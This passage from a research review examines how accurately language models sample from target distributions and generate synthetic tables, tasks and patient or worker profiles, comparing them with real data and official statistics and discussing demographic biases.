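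Training can narrow the gap. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) is an early attempt to make models spread their probability over many valid outputs, from two-digit numbers to whole biographies. Arabi and colleagues found that training directly on the target probabilities works but damages the model's other abilities. They instead sample a batch of answers and give each answer x the reward

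2(q(x) − p̂(x)),

where q(x) is its target probability and p̂(x) is its share among the other answers in the batch. If the target is 30% heads and 60% of the other answers are heads, heads earns −0.6 and tails +0.6. This training largely preserved general abilities and cut the probability of heads for the 0.5% coin from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times too high. On families of distributions that the training had not included, the median excess distance was 0.38.

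### Separate calls, one long list, and code

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions, once as a single list and once in 1,000 separate calls. A set of values failed if a true random sample would fit the distribution that badly less than 1% of the time. With separate calls, ten models failed every distribution and the other passed one. With lists, the median model passed one and the best passed six.

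Earlier draws in the context evidently help models match the target distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result for coin flips, where models came closer to the target after seeing a sequence of real draws. A model writing a list can make up for a shortage of heads, but this can also make the list too regular. In the most accurate list of biased coin flips, the share of heads was within 0.004 percentage points of the requested 70%, while the share in a thousand real flips is usually off by about one point.

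Zhang and colleagues collected 600 die rolls from Gemini 2.5 Pro in lists of five. Four faces came up 120 times each, a fifth 117 times and the sixth three times. These totals would result if every list contained five different numbers, but five rolls of a real die are all different only 9% of the time. In the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested with lists of up to 2,000 values, the lists drifted away from the target distribution after about 1,000 values.

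Models prompted in separate calls also missed the target proportions when these were part of a writing task. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, with shares for sex and ethnicity taken from the US census. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%, and made 33.5% of the people Asian instead of 6.5%. Llama 3.3 put 96% of its people in green coats, although the prompt asked for seven colours in equal shares. Heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but none of the models exceeded 6 cm. In another task, the models wrote medical multiple-choice questions and had to spread the correct answers evenly over four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put 55% of the correct answers at C and 5% at A.

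Running code avoids the problem. In the usual workaround, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the model writes a short program that draws the samples with a numerical library. For example, a program can pick each patient's age, sex and diagnosis before the model writes the rest of the record. The workaround depends on running the program. GPT-4o did almost as badly as before when the prompt explained a sampling algorithm in words for it to follow, because the algorithm needs a random number and the model's random numbers are biased.

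### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba's *String Seed of Thought* (2025) gets around that bias without outside software. The model first writes a random-looking string, then applies a fixed rule to turn it into an answer. For example, it might add up numerical codes for the characters, divide by 100 and choose A if the remainder is below 70.

This can work because a long string combines many weak sources of randomness. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability p, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then odd with probability

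(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

If each character in a string independently has a 0.3 probability of being odd, the sum of the characters is odd 30% of the time with one character, 49.5% with five and 49.995% with ten. The method fails if the model writes nearly the same string every time or makes arithmetic mistakes. Misaki and Akiba report nearly ideal frequencies and find that longer reasoning improves randomness, but the method works best on highly capable models.

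### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues designed a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling to counter typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. They measured this bias in a dataset where people had rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated how likely each response was under two base models. When a response's likelihood was one standard deviation higher than the other's, its odds of getting the better helpfulness rating were 42% higher with one base model and 47% higher with the other. In four more preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4, the preferred response was also the more likely one in about 52% to 62% of pairs.

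This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so the raters may partly have rewarded better writing. The regression also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the theory uses the log-probability of the whole response. The regression is therefore better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its size.

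The prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability, sampled at random from the full distribution. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, to reach the tail. The idea is that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several, with probabilities that may resemble those of the base model. These are the averages across the models tested:

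| Measure | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolls, KL divergence from uniform | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Open questions, share of valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Open questions, share of answers that are correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Diversity of poems (0 to 100) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Diversity of jokes (0 to 100) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

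Most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Adding probabilities helps a little, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from it. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with a plain list and 87% with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the probabilities helped slightly.

Verbalized Sampling does not produce fair dice rolls either. In its best-known example, again Gemini's 600 rolls, the KL divergence fell from 0.753 to 0.014. Multiplying 0.014 by twice the number of rolls gives 16.8, which can be compared to a chi-square statistic. A fair die would exceed 15.1 only 1% of the time, so these rolls would still fail a fairness test at the 1% level.

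In a simulation of conversations about giving to charity, the better of two versions of the method reduced the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations from 0.39 to 0.20. But the average error per conversation barely changed, from about $0.65 to $0.63, so the simulated group became more realistic but not much better at predicting who gives.

Each request takes longer and uses more tokens, and quality drops when the prompt asks for too many candidates. Smaller models gain less diversity and lose more quality. For the 1.5B model that Arabi and colleagues tested, the best prompt or decoding change removed only 19% of the error.

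### From coins to populations

Zhang and colleagues also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often the states' names appear in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, the model had mostly answered California. The frequencies in the text need not match the states' populations.

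Sampling tests cannot detect this kind of error, because they supply the target distribution or use a well-known one. A one-line program can pass every coin test without containing any information about how common hip fractures are. A model that fails these tests can still be used to produce realistic data, since a developer can vary the prompts or draw the characteristics with code. The result then depends on whether the model's estimates of the proportions are accurate. GPT-4o's descriptions were within 0.03 of the target when the prompt stated it, but the average distance was 0.22 when the model had to estimate Americans' answers to 100 real survey questions. Even a perfect sampler would reproduce the errors in those estimates.

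## Generated tables and prediction tasks compared with real datasets

Requests for data often don't specify any proportions. A researcher might ask for a list of foods labeled "healthy" or "unhealthy", with the sodium, fat and protein content of each. The model then has to determine the range of each value, how the values vary together and how they relate to the label. Checking whether these are right requires comparing the output with real data.

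Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, compared learning problems generated by Anthropic's Claude 2 (released July 2023) with real datasets. They wanted to test ecological rationality, the idea that people's ways of learning suit the problems they meet in everyday life. Testing it requires thousands of realistic learning problems, far more than collections of real datasets contain.

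### Generating the tasks

In a category-learning task, a learner sees one item at a time, guesses which of two categories it belongs to and then finds out the answer. Jagadish and colleagues used Claude 2 to generate such tasks. They first asked it to name the features and the two categories for 250 experiments at a time. Then they gave it one set of names, such as sodium, fat and protein with the categories healthy and unhealthy, and asked for a list of items with a number for each feature. One line of the food task reads 250, 15, 20, healthy. They told it that the category should be predictable from the features, but the prompt contained no rows of real data and no statistics.

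Sampling at temperature 1 produced 11,518 tasks with three features, 8,950 with four and 12,911 with six. Music, food and vehicles were especially common topics. The model generated each task's rows as one long list, sometimes extended by a second request, so each row could depend on the earlier ones.

### Comparing them with 28 real datasets

The real data came from OpenML-CC18, a collection of datasets for testing classifiers. Jagadish and colleagues took the 28 datasets with two categories and no missing values, and kept the four features in each that were individually most strongly linked to the category. They also made artificial tasks by formula. For the simpler kind, they drew the features independently from a normal distribution and assigned the category according to whether their randomly weighted sum was positive.

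| Check | Claude 2's tasks | Real tasks | Hand-made tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy of a logistic regression | about 75% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| Average correlation between features | 0.11 | 0.21 | none |
| Sparsity (Gini coefficient) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Relationship to the category | mostly linear | mostly linear | all linear |

Logistic regression is a simple predictor that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal those weights are. For d weights of size w₁ to w_d, it is

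G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ).

With four features, G is 0 if all of them matter equally and 0.75 if only one matters.

On the first three checks, Claude 2's tasks differ from the hand-made ones in the direction of the real data, but on correlation and sparsity they cover only about half the distance. Their features are about half as correlated as real ones, and their sparsity is a little closer to the hand-made value than to the real one. Some of the gap in correlation may come from how the researchers prepared the real data. They kept only the four features that best predict the category, which probably raised the real correlation, because features that each predict the category well tend to correlate with each other.

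Jagadish and colleagues also calculated the KL divergence between the histograms of the real and artificial tasks. The last row of this table is for another hand-made set of tasks, in which small random neural networks assigned the categories.

| Compared with real tasks | Feature correlations | Sparsity | Linearity | Feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's tasks | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
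| Hand-made, linear | 7.76 | 2.82 | 2.53 | 1.68 |
| Hand-made, neural network | 7.77 | 8.64 | 2.53 | 1.68 |

Claude 2 looks much better on these numbers than on the averages because KL divergence rises sharply when values found in the real data are nearly absent from the generated data. Some real datasets contain features that are almost perfectly correlated, which practically never happens when features are drawn independently. Claude 2's tasks have a similar peak, which is a real success, but much of the gap between its divergence of 0.27 and the 7.76 for the hand-made tasks reflects how poor those tasks are. Nor is 0.27 especially small. The smoking example gave only 0.044 even with an entire relationship missing, although the choice of histogram bins also affects the value.

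The neural-network tasks were meant to be nonlinear, but their divergence for linearity is the same as that of the linear tasks, which suggests that they were linear too. Their random weights were very small, and a network with small weights behaves almost like a linear formula.

### How much the match proves

A real dataset and one labelled by Claude 2 can have the same accuracy ceiling for different reasons. Real categories are hard to predict partly because the data leave out some of their causes, whereas Claude 2 may have labelled similar items inconsistently.

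The test of linearity also favours linear answers in small datasets. It compares a logistic regression with one that adds squares and products of the features, and it penalises every extra term. With four features there are ten extra terms. For a task with 100 rows, the more flexible model must improve the log-likelihood by

10 × log(100) / 2 ≈ 23

before the test prefers it. A task can therefore count as linear because it has too few rows to show a curve.

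The comparison also uses only 28 real datasets, but the significance tests for sparsity seem to involve hundreds of real tasks. This suggests the researchers split the datasets and treated the pieces as separate observations. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the paper's standard errors of about 0.01.

OpenML-CC18 is also not a random sample of the problems people face. Of the 23 datasets that Jagadish and colleagues used in a later test, five are about predicting software defects and one is about tic-tac-toe. Nobody knows how often such problems should occur in a realistic collection, or whether music and food should be as common as Claude 2 made them. The paper also notes that the generated data are centred on the United States and the West.

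The most important limitation is that none of the checks depends on what the features mean. Swapping "healthy" and "unhealthy" in every row of the food task would leave the accuracy, correlations, sparsity and linearity unchanged. The comparison is evidence that Claude 2 could roughly reproduce the structure of prediction problems, but it doesn't test whether the generated data correctly showed which foods are healthy, let alone whether they matched population rates such as how many people smoke.

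The result may not hold for other models. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 usually wrote code that drew feature values evenly across a range and applied a simple rule, such as requiring the sum of two features to exceed the third. Its tasks were statistically similar to the hand-made ones. Code makes the random draws accurate, but the data will contain correlations and noise only if the model writes them into the program.

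### Training a network on the generated tasks

Jagadish and colleagues then trained a small neural network on Claude 2's tasks, a method they call ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI. The network sees a series of items with their categories and predicts the category of the next item. Training adjusts it to maximise the average of

Σₜ log p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is an item and yₜ its category. After 500,000 rounds on different batches of tasks, the researchers froze the network. It could still learn a new task from the examples in its input, and the kinds of task it had seen determined what it expected.

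The first test of ERMI used a classic experiment from 1961, in which people learned six rules for sorting shapes that differ in form, size and colour. The mean squared difference between ERMI's error rates and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for an identical network trained on the linear hand-made tasks. But ERMI did not reproduce the well-known finding that people make fewer errors with the second rule than with the next three. The second rule might put black triangles and white squares in one category, and white triangles and black squares in the other. People made errors on 5.7% of trials with this rule and on 10% to 12% with the next three. ERMI's error rates for all four were between 8.3% and 8.9%, and the second rule's was the highest.

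In data from 96 adults who learned four of these rules, ERMI best explained the choices of an estimated 43% of people. An older Bayesian model best explained the choices of 41%, and the networks trained on hand-made tasks did so for 10% and 5%. Claude 2 itself learned the rules faster than people did, and its error rates were less similar to theirs than ERMI's were.

These results support the idea that Claude 2's tasks resemble what people are used to, but they don't show that the tasks match the real world. Claude 2 learned from text that people wrote, so its tasks may reflect what people believe about food or music. A network trained on those tasks could learn as people do even if the beliefs were wrong. Distinguishing the effect of people's beliefs from that of real-world statistics would require a network trained on real tasks, and Jagadish and colleagues considered OpenML-CC18 too small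 for that.

ERMI's performance on real prediction problems is more direct evidence. For each of 23 OpenML-CC18 datasets, the researchers made 20 small problems, each with four features, 30 examples to learn from and 70 to predict. ERMI's average accuracy was 70.95%, against 70.51% for TabPFN, a much larger network trained on artificial tables, and 70.17% for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The researchers call this state-of-the-art, but the lead over TabPFN is smaller than either network's standard error. ERMI was more accurate than TabPFN on 13 datasets, less accurate on nine and equal on one.

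The comparison with networks of the same size provides stronger evidence. ERMI was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the network trained on neural-network tasks and 10 points more accurate than the one trained on linear tasks. Only the training data differed, so Claude 2's tasks must contain useful structure that the tasks generated by the two formulas lacked. A better formula might close the gap, and TabPFN, which was also trained on artificial tables, nearly closes it.

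### Functions and decisions

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) extended their method to other kinds of task, again using Claude 2. They generated about 10,000 tasks that relate one quantity to another, such as calorie intake to weight. About 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the linear ones sloped upwards. They compared these tasks with 60 real regression datasets, each reduced to one feature, and concluded that the mix reflects regularities in the real environment.

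The percentages depend on how the relationships were sorted. Every task was assigned to one of the four families, even if it fit none of them well. The quadratic family included only parabolas that turn at zero, so any other parabola was placed in a different family. Each generated task also had only 20 points, which makes it hard to tell a slight curve from a noisy straight line.

For decision-making, Claude 2 generated three sets of about 7,000 tasks. It was told to list features in order of importance for one set and to use features that all increase with the target for another, and it received neither instruction for the third. The baseline was this third set rather than real data, so the comparison shows that Claude 2 followed the instructions, but not that its tasks resemble real decisions.

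Networks trained on these tasks matched human behaviour well across 15 experiments, including those on category learning. In one experiment, people looked at scattered points and drew the curve they thought the points came from. When they had to continue the curve beyond the points, ERMI's mean squared error in predicting their drawings was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a network trained on functions psychologists had chosen by hand.

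### Generators that learn from a real table

Claude 2 received no real rows, so any resemblance to real data had to come from its earlier training. Most systems for generating tables start with a real table. An influential early example is GReaT, which Borisov and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *On The Role of Prompt Construction In Enhancing Efficacy and Efficiency* (2024), GReaT turns each row into text and fine-tunes a pre-trained language model to predict the next token. A row might become "age is 39, sex is female, income is 30,000". GReaT also shuffles the columns, because they have no natural order. After training, a user can supply values for any of the columns and the model fills in the rest.

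Training a language model on a real table largely avoids reporting bias, provided the table represents the population well. A good match between the generated and real tables is evidence that the model can learn a table, but not that it had already learned the table's facts before this training. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, predictors trained on data from GReaT outperformed those trained on data from most earlier generators, but GReaT was slow to sample from. Its successor TabuLa starts from a network with random weights, so its tables don't draw on knowledge learned from text.

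Putting a few real rows in the prompt is a compromise between the two approaches, but the model then tends to copy whatever is unusual about those rows. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) used 80 example rows and deliberately skewed a growing share of them. For a Qwen model on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between generated and real numerical columns rose from 0.258 to 0.405. Someone with only 80 real rows probably could not detect the shift, because they would have no larger table for comparison.

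In several newer systems, the language model writes a program that generates the rows instead of writing them itself. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) has the model design a generation strategy and write it as code, which an expert can inspect and correct. This also reduces the privacy risk of putting real records into prompts or training text. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol in a system called GENSCRIPT. On four datasets, GENSCRIPT scored between 0.874 and 0.984 for Shape, which measures how well each column's distribution matches the real data. It ranked second of four systems on one dataset and third on the other three.

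GENSCRIPT's sampler uses the marginal distribution of each column, so a high Shape score is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence about relationships between columns. Adult, one of the datasets, contains US census data and records education twice, as a diploma and as a number, so only 16 pairs of values are possible. A sampler that drew the two columns separately could produce 256 pairs and still match both marginals perfectly.

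Other researchers continue to train generators on the table itself. *TabDLM* (2026) uses diffusion, a technique that builds a record by gradually removing noise. Predictors trained on its output did better than predictors trained on real data for the Default dataset, but results dropped noticeably for the Beijing dataset. The paper suggests this happened because many values in the column to be predicted were missing, and filling them in with the average distorted the distribution.

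Good scores on famous datasets may also come partly from memory. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) warns that tests of table generators often rely on small, well-known datasets, which a model may have seen in pre-training. When *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) gave a language model sample rows and asked for the column names, the model got none of them right but identified the source as the Adult dataset. Memory is less likely to explain Claude 2's tasks, since so many were about music, food and vehicles.

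### Relationships that the usual scores miss

Researchers mostly compare the generators above on marginals, pairwise correlations and the accuracy of a predictor trained on their data. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) shows how a table can score well on these measures and still be wrong. Its example is a table about two balls, with columns for density, volume, mass, distance and gravitational force. SMOTE, a simple method that creates new rows by blending similar real ones, beat the other generators on conventional measures, but its rows violated most of the physical laws that connect the columns.

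Tests of conditional independence show whether the generated data follow these laws. For example, once a ball's mass is known, its volume does not help predict the Earth's pull on it. If volume still helps predict the pull among generated balls of equal mass, the generator has not reproduced the relationship. A table's score is the share of statements about which columns are independent or dependent that pass a statistical test at the 1% level.

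Researchers rarely know the true causal structure of real data, so Jiang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require it, called global utility, which takes each column in turn and predicts it from the others. If only one column is tested, a generator can score well by getting that column's relationships right, even if the rest of the table is wrong. They ran over 150,000 evaluations of 13 generators on 29 datasets and concluded that optimising for marginals and a single prediction task isn't enough.

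Generated tables can break even exact rules between columns. *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation* (2025) reports an earlier comparison by the same researchers in which no generator preserved both functional and logical dependencies. In a functional dependency, one column's value determines another's, as with the two education columns in Adult, while in a logical dependency it only limits which values the other column can take. Correlations are a poor check for such rules because a few impossible rows in a large table barely change the correlations.

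A more direct approach is to extract rules from the real data. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* fits decision trees to a small real table, turns their branches into readable rules and merges the noisy or overlapping ones. A language model then follows the rules when it writes new rows, and the paper reports that this improved the data for language models of different sizes. Researchers can also test a generated table by comparing how often each rule holds there and in the real table. Momosaki and colleagues similarly checked a single rule by looking for hip-fracture patients with more therapy than their stay allowed. But a decision tree finds only rules that help predict its target column, so a thorough test would need trees for every column.

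## Model probabilities compared with official statistics

A generated table can have realistic correlations even if the model that produced it cannot accurately state any real rate, such as the share of American 16-year-olds who have tried marijuana. Official surveys measure thousands of such rates. Plečko and colleagues built a benchmark from ten US sources covering health, drug use, household finances, social attitudes, education, jobs and arrests.

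In 75 tasks, the model must give the distribution of one variable for each value of another, such as party affiliation by age. Another 94 tasks have a yes-or-no outcome and two to five conditioning variables, such as diabetes by age, sex and income. Few respondents share any one combination of five characteristics, so for these tasks the researchers estimated the true rates with a predictor fitted to the survey data.

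### Two ways of asking

The benchmark has two types of question about each rate. One is multiple choice, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the options "yes" and "no". The researchers record the probability the model gives to each option's letter. If the letter for "yes" gets 0.01 and the letter for "no" gets 0.03, the model's estimated rate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. They average over different orders of the options because models tend to be biased towards particular letters.

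The other way is to ask the model for the probability itself. The options are 0%, 100% and the five-point bands in between, and the researchers take the midpoint of the band to which the model assigns the highest probability. Stating a likelihood is closer to reciting a figure, while answer probabilities are closer to how a model writes records, since it draws each record from probabilities of this kind.

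### The score

The error for a task is the L1 distance between the true and estimated distributions, averaged over the groups x according to their size:

D = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|.

The score compares this with D₀, the error of a baseline without any knowledge of the population:

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − D/D₀).

One baseline gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes in the harder tasks, a second baseline predicts the more common outcome for everybody with certainty, and D₀ is the smaller of the two baselines' errors. An error too small to distinguish from the survey's sampling error receives a perfect score of 100.

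Suppose the true rates in three equally large age groups are 10%, 30% and 50%, and a model's estimates are 20%, 30% and 35%. Each error counts twice, because the share of "no" answers is off by the same amount, so D = 2 × (0.10 + 0 + 0.15)/3 = 0.167.

| Estimate | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 30% | 35% | 0.167 | 58 |
| Overall mean for everyone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.267 | 33 |
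| Equal probabilities | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.400 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.600 | 0 |

The same error lowers the score much more when the outcome is rare. If the true rates are 2%, 4% and 6%, always answering "no" has an error of only 0.08. A model that doubled every rate, to 4%, 8% and 12%, would have the same error and score zero, even though its relative risks were exactly right. A model that gave everyone the overall mean of 4% would score 67. A model can therefore score zero even when its estimates contain a good deal of information about who is at higher risk.

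### Low scores, and a simple number that beats them

When the researchers used answer probabilities, the best open models averaged 22 out of 100 on the 75 simpler tasks and 17 on the others. When they used stated likelihoods, the best averages were 41 and 33. The higher scores for stated likelihoods fit the sampling experiments, in which models could often describe a distribution that they could not draw from. However, the stated likelihoods were still poor.

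OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini answered 63 of the harder tasks, using only stated likelihoods, and scored higher than the open models. A baseline that assigned everyone the overall mean scored 46 on the same tasks. If the scale had set this baseline as zero, every model would have scored close to zero.

The baseline, which uses the real overall rate for everybody, is the right comparison for a developer who needs realistic data. Overall rates are usually easy to look up, and using one for everybody worked about as well as asking a model about each group. The baseline is a less convincing measure of what the models know, because it contains a real statistic that they were not given. As the example with rare outcomes shows, getting the overall level wrong can lower a score more than missing every difference between groups. Plečko and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust knowledge of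 real-world distributions. The scores support this for the rates themselves, but they are weaker evidence that the models don't know how rates differ between groups.

The models did best on arrests, census data, degrees and occupations. For three of these four sources, the agencies publish the exact figures on their websites. The researchers looked for signs that two open models had memorised the questions and found none, though a model could learn a published table without seeing a question about it. Training against social bias seems to explain little of the low scores. Scores were slightly lower on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the other 51, but they were low on both.

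Web search did not help either, as GPT-4.1 still scored zero on all 11 tasks where it had scored zero without it. This is a narrow test, since eight of the 11 tasks are about marijuana use. Scores also cannot go below zero, so a very bad estimate could have improved somewhat without raising the score.

The researchers also tested whether training could teach models the missing rates. They drew 2,500 people from the drug-use survey and had another model write a short story about each that included all of the person's answers. They did the same with a health survey, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. On drug use, when the models were asked to state likelihoods, Llama improved on six of the ten simpler tasks and Mistral on three. Neither improved on any of the 33 harder ones. Results for the health survey were mixed, and some scores fell. The models were trained on stories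 but tested on multiple-choice questions, so they might have produced better rates when writing new stories. Table generators such as GReaT avoid this mismatch because they train on rows and generate rows.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from spring 2025, so current models may do better. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from newer models on a related task. It tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 films and songs released after the models' training data ended. The models estimated what share of YouTube comments was positive, or was about the acting or the lyrics. When they had only background information, such as the cast and plot, their estimates were more accurate than assuming an even split. But an even split is easy to beat, and assuming the same typical mix of comments for every film might beat it too.

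When the prompt included 50 comments, GPT-5.1's estimates were much closer, with a total variation distance of 0.07 for single variables and 0.15 for joint distributions. An even split would have had distances of 0.35 and 0.52. At least for newer models, the difficulty with official statistics probably comes more from missing information than from working with proportions.

### Patients in generated cases

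The benchmark's questions are about rates, but developers usually ask models for examples. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases for each of 18 diagnoses, using ten prompts, and compared the patients' demographics with published US figures. Of the 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 966 were Black and 835 were women. In cases that specified sex, 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. These diseases are more common in these groups, but GPT-4 exaggerated the differences. It also wrote too many male patients for diseases that affect both sexes at similar rates, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer.

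Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, repeated the experiment with 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of them, by 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4o produced too many men for 11, by 19 points, and too many women for the other four, by 17 points.

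Decoding cannot be the main cause of these errors. Both studies used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a majority larger but leaves an even split even. About half of real patients with heart failure are men, but 90% of GPT-4's were. About 61% of real heart attack patients are men, so a model with the right probabilities would have produced about 65% at this temperature. GPT-4o produced 93%. Typicality bias would also leave an even split even, because raising two equal probabilities to the same power keeps them equal, so the models must have favoured men for some other reason. Krieger and colleagues point to the under-representation of women in the cardiovascular literature, which would mean that the text differs from the world.

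Models that reason before they answer do not seem to choose more representative patients. Docking and colleagues used the same 18 diagnoses and found a median excess of Black patients of 31 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 points for o3-mini, compared with 15 points for GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because they took its figure from the earlier study instead of running the model again. They also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, then chose a patient from that group without citing any figures.

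Simple instructions did not fix the problem in the GPT-4 study. Asking the model to consider how common the disease is in each group changed little. Asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. Mentioning Canada produced more White patients for most diseases, although, according to Zack and colleagues, Canada is more diverse than the United States.

Men are also over-represented in cases written for other countries. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared 250 simulated British patients from each of two models with the UK census. Men made up 65% of GPT-3.5's patients and 93% of those from a GPT-4 model, against 49% of the population. The census is only a rough comparison because patients differ from the general population, but a general mix of patients is unlikely to be 93% male.

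Other characteristics depend much more on the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared cases generated by three Chinese models with national surveys in China. Among real patients with diabetes, 45.5% have little education, compared with 84% in Ernie's cases, 27% in Baichuan's and 15% in Qwen's. Qwen also produced more than twice the real share of diabetes patients from ethnic minorities, while Baichuan produced none. Differences in the models' training data or tuning presumably matter as well, because if the errors came only from the way people write about diabetes in Chinese, all three models should have erred in roughly the same direction.

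### Workers in generated profiles

Statistics on occupations make it possible to separate two kinds of error. Let p be the real share of women in an occupation and q the generated share. If the log-odds follow a straight line,

log(q/(1 − q)) = a + b log(p/(1 − p)),

then b above 1 means that the model exaggerates existing majorities, and a other than 0 means that it adds or removes women everywhere. Sampling at temperature T from the correct shares gives a = 0 and b = 1/T. Sharpening can therefore account for exaggeration but not for a general shift.

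van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, fitted lines of this kind to over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium wrote the profiles, each in a separate request. All four exaggerated the sex differences between occupations, and they mostly gave each occupation a single dominant sex. For race, there were large general shifts. White workers were under-represented by 31 points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

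Most American workers are White, so sharpening would have raised their share. Part of the 31-point gap arises because the official figures also count Hispanic workers under a race, usually White, whereas the models seldom gave a person more than one label. This difference in counting does not explain why the models produced too many Hispanic workers.

Stories that language models generate about work tend to overrepresent women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes (2025)* compared ten models on 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of these occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. All ten models wrote about men less often than labour statistics or people's stereotypes of the same jobs would suggest.

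Some of this comes from post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the open model OLMo 3 at each training stage by having it write stories about workers whose sex the prompt didn't specify. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example responses, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For an occupation where the base model wrote about women half the time, these ratios would raise the share of female characters to 70%, 73% and 76%.

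The example responses contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and men appeared more often for most of the 15 occupations, so copying these frequencies cannot explain the shift toward women. The comparison between the base and tuned models has a weakness, because the base model completed a first-person description while the tuned models followed an instruction to write a story. In a preliminary check, the base model already overrepresented women relative to labour statistics for nearly all of 84 occupations, so the skew existed before tuning.

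The models generate too many men in medical cases and too many women in stories about work, which a general preference for one sex would not explain. They may have learned what the typical person is like in each kind of document. If so, a developer who checks the sex ratio in generated patient records learns little about the ratio in customer profiles from the same model.

### The right direction, the wrong size

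A developer may need to know how strongly one variable affects another rather than how common each is. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst combines data with a prior distribution, which describes what is already known about a quantity. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) reports priors from Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for the effects of six risk factors on heart disease and of eight factors on the strength of concrete. Each model produced a confident set of priors and a more cautious one.

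The confident priors had the correct direction for every variable. Men have a higher risk of heart disease, for instance, and adding water weakens concrete. The sizes of the effects were less reliable. To measure the mismatch, Riegler and colleagues used the KL divergence between the estimate from the data and the prior. If both are normal distributions, with means m and m₀ and standard deviations s and s₀, it equals

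log(s₀/s) + (s² + (m − m₀)²)/(2s₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the data give an effect of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A prior centred on 0.4 has a divergence of 18.8 if its standard deviation is 0.1, but only 1.2 if it is 0.6. An almost empty prior, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, has a divergence of 3.4. The measure thus penalises vagueness mildly and misplaced confidence severely. These are the averages over the variables in each dataset:

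| Model | Heart disease, confident | Heart disease, cautious | Concrete, confident | Concrete, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

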